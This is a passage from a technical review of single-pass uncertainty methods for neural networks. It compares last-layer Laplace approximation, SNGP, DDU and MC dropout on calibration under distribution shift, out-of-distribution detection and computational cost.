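| Spoken commands | 78.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

The one-pass method took about 9 to 19 ms per prediction, at most 20% longer than the plain network, and used at most 5% more memory. MC dropout took up to 28 times as long, and the differences in energy use were similar.

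We would not expect an approximation to be more accurate than the method it approximates. One possible reason is that Qendro and colleagues gave each input a variance, taken from the training data, whereas ordinary MC dropout treats the input as exact. Their method therefore averages over perturbed inputs as well as dropout masks.

The study provides little evidence about calibration. It reports a lower NLL than 30 dropout passes on two of the three tasks, but it calculates NLL with a formula for numerical predictions rather than class probabilities. Qendro and colleagues mixed rotated sensor readings and background sounds into their data to make them more realistic. They did not compare results on clean and shifted data or measure ECE, so the effect of a shift on the method's calibration is unknown.

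### A Gaussian around the last layer

The Laplace approximation replaces random masks with a Gaussian distribution over the trained weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* analyses the last-layer version of this method for two-class classification.

1. Train the network as usual, and treat everything before the last layer as a fixed function that turns an input into a vector of features, h.
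2. Centre a Gaussian on the trained weights of the last layer.
3. Add up p_n(1 − p_n) h_n h_nᵀ over the training examples, where p_n is the predicted probability for example n and h_n its features. Add 1/σ_0² to each diagonal entry, where σ_0² is the variance of the prior. The inverse of this matrix is the covariance C of the Gaussian.
4. For a new input, calculate the variance of its logit, v = hᵀCh, and divide the logit by √(1 + πv/8).

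The last step works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. In directions of feature space that the training examples cover well, C is small, so v is small and confidence hardly changes. With v at 0, a logit of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993. The confidence drops to 0.992 if v is 0.2 and to 0.84 if v is 20.

The method needs one pass over the training data to compute C, but no retraining. With 512 features and two classes, C has 262,144 entries and takes about 1 MB. With ten classes, a full covariance matrix takes about 105 MB, so engineers often store a simplified version. In the two-class case, step 4 never changes the predicted class, whereas MC dropout can.

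An engineer can choose σ_0² after training. A larger value lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs, where the network may become underconfident.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that last-layer Laplace ignores uncertainty in the features and can be overconfident unless training constrains them. Last-layer dropout has the same limitation. The Laplace approximation that greatly reduced ECE in language models covered adapter weights throughout the network, so its success is not direct evidence for a last-layer version.

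### Distance and density in feature space

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) tries to keep unfamiliar inputs from getting familiar features. It changes an ordinary network in two ways.

The first change, spectral normalization, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. It works together with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer's own contribution can change a distance by at most half, two inputs end up between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart as before, so different inputs cannot end up with the same features. The guarantee weakens with depth, since after ten such layers the distance could be between 0.001 and 58 times the original.

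SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A fixed set of random cosine functions transforms the features, and the network learns a weight for each function. The dot product of two transformed inputs falls from about 1 towards 0 as the distance between their original features grows. SNGP then applies the Laplace approximation to the learned weights. For an input far from all the training examples, the average logits move towards zero and the variance returns to its prior value, so the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes. The RBF networks that Hein and colleagues analysed behave similarly.

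Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) also uses spectral normalization but keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it runs the training data through the network once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It scores a new input by its density under these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is, and a low density marks the input as unfamiliar. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1, the density is 61% of the maximum at a distance of 1 from the centre and 0.0004% at a distance of 5.

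The density is a separate score that does not change the softmax probabilities, so DDU's confidence can be badly calibrated even when its density correctly identifies unfamiliar inputs. An engineer must also set a density threshold and decide how the system should handle flagged inputs. Like the density model of Pearce and colleagues, DDU misses images that differ from the training data but produce similar features.

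#### Comparisons from 2026

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* compared SNGP with a plain transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. SNGP made almost no difference to calibration at any level of corruption.

| ECE on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.131 | 0.209 |
| SNGP | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.207 |
| The paper's own method | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.160 |

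The paper's own method builds a Gaussian process into the transformer's attention layers, where the model combines information from different parts of the image. Its better result suggests that uncertainty in earlier layers can help. But the transformers were small and only about 72% accurate on clean images, and SNGP might do better in the residual networks that suit its theory. The corruption test did not include MC dropout, but on clean images MC dropout's ECE was 0.064, about the same as SNGP's.

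*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) found a variant of SNGP more useful than dropout for neural networks that predict which particles stay on a stable path in an accelerator. In one machine configuration, MC dropout predicted too small a stable region, and its uncertainty was highest around that incorrect boundary. DDU was accurate but gave unexpectedly high uncertainty inside the stable region. The SNGP variant gave high uncertainty mainly near the real boundary. This is a single example judged from pictures, with no measure of calibration.

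DDU did well on clean images but badly on corrupted ones in *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026). The study trained segmentation networks on greenhouse photographs of sweet pepper plants and tested them with seven kinds of corruption, including blur, darkness and rotation, at five levels. In the table, accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and computation is in billions of multiply-and-add operations per image.

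| Method | Overlap, clean | ECE, clean | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.669 | 0.0049 | 230 |
| MC dropout, five passes | 0.651 | 0.0049 | 1,148 |
| DDU | 0.655 | 0.0019 | 320 |

DDU needed just over a quarter of the computation of MC dropout and had the lowest clean ECE of all the methods tested. But its calibration deteriorated fastest under corruption and became worse than MC dropout's. Farag and colleagues also found that dropout and the ensembles generally stayed better calibrated under shift than temperature scaling and similar adjustments. MC dropout was not very robust, and they suspect that the position of the dropout layers and the number of passes affected its results.

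They propose a competing method, an ensemble of small adapters, which performed best under most of the corruptions. Their networks were transformers, and they argue that spectral normalization may conflict with the way transformers keep features distinct. The study is therefore stronger evidence against DDU in transformers than against DDU in general.

DDU did better at detecting foreign inputs, the task it was designed for. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues compared it with five-pass MC dropout and a Laplace approximation, which may have covered more than the last layer. The table gives AUROCs for telling foreign images from familiar ones.

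| Familiar images | Foreign images | MC dropout | DDU | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| MiniImageNet (everyday photographs) | CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Blood cells | Tissue samples | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.942 |
| Tissue samples | Blood cells | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.447 |

DDU also beat MC dropout in all three segmentation tests, so it was better in six of seven comparisons with about a fifth of the computation. The Laplace approximation was much less consistent. It was the best of the three on CIFAR-10 but worse than chance on tissue samples, where it tended to be more uncertain about familiar images than foreign ones. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.011 for MC dropout and 0.018 for DDU. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues did not measure these methods' calibration under covariate shift.

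### Costs and evidence side by side

In the last column of this table, "untested" means that none of the studies described above measured the method's calibration under shift.

| Method | Passes per input | Extra training | Extra storage | Calibration under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late dropout with stored activations | 1 full pass, then T − 1 passes through the last layers | None if the network already has late dropout | One layer's activations | Little or no gain on corrupted CIFAR-10; less overconfident than softmax on noisy text features |
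| One dropout pass per video frame | 1 | None if the network already has dropout | A running average or the last few outputs | Untested |
| Mean and variance through the layers | 1, with two values per unit | None if the network trained with dropout | Up to 5% more memory | Untested |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | No retraining; one pass over the training data | Covariance of the last layer's weights | Untested |
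| SNGP | 1 | Training with spectral normalization and a new last layer | Random functions and a covariance matrix | No gain over a plain transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
| DDU | 1 | Training with spectral normalization, then one pass over the training data | A mean and covariance for each class | Worse than five-pass MC dropout on corrupted plant images |
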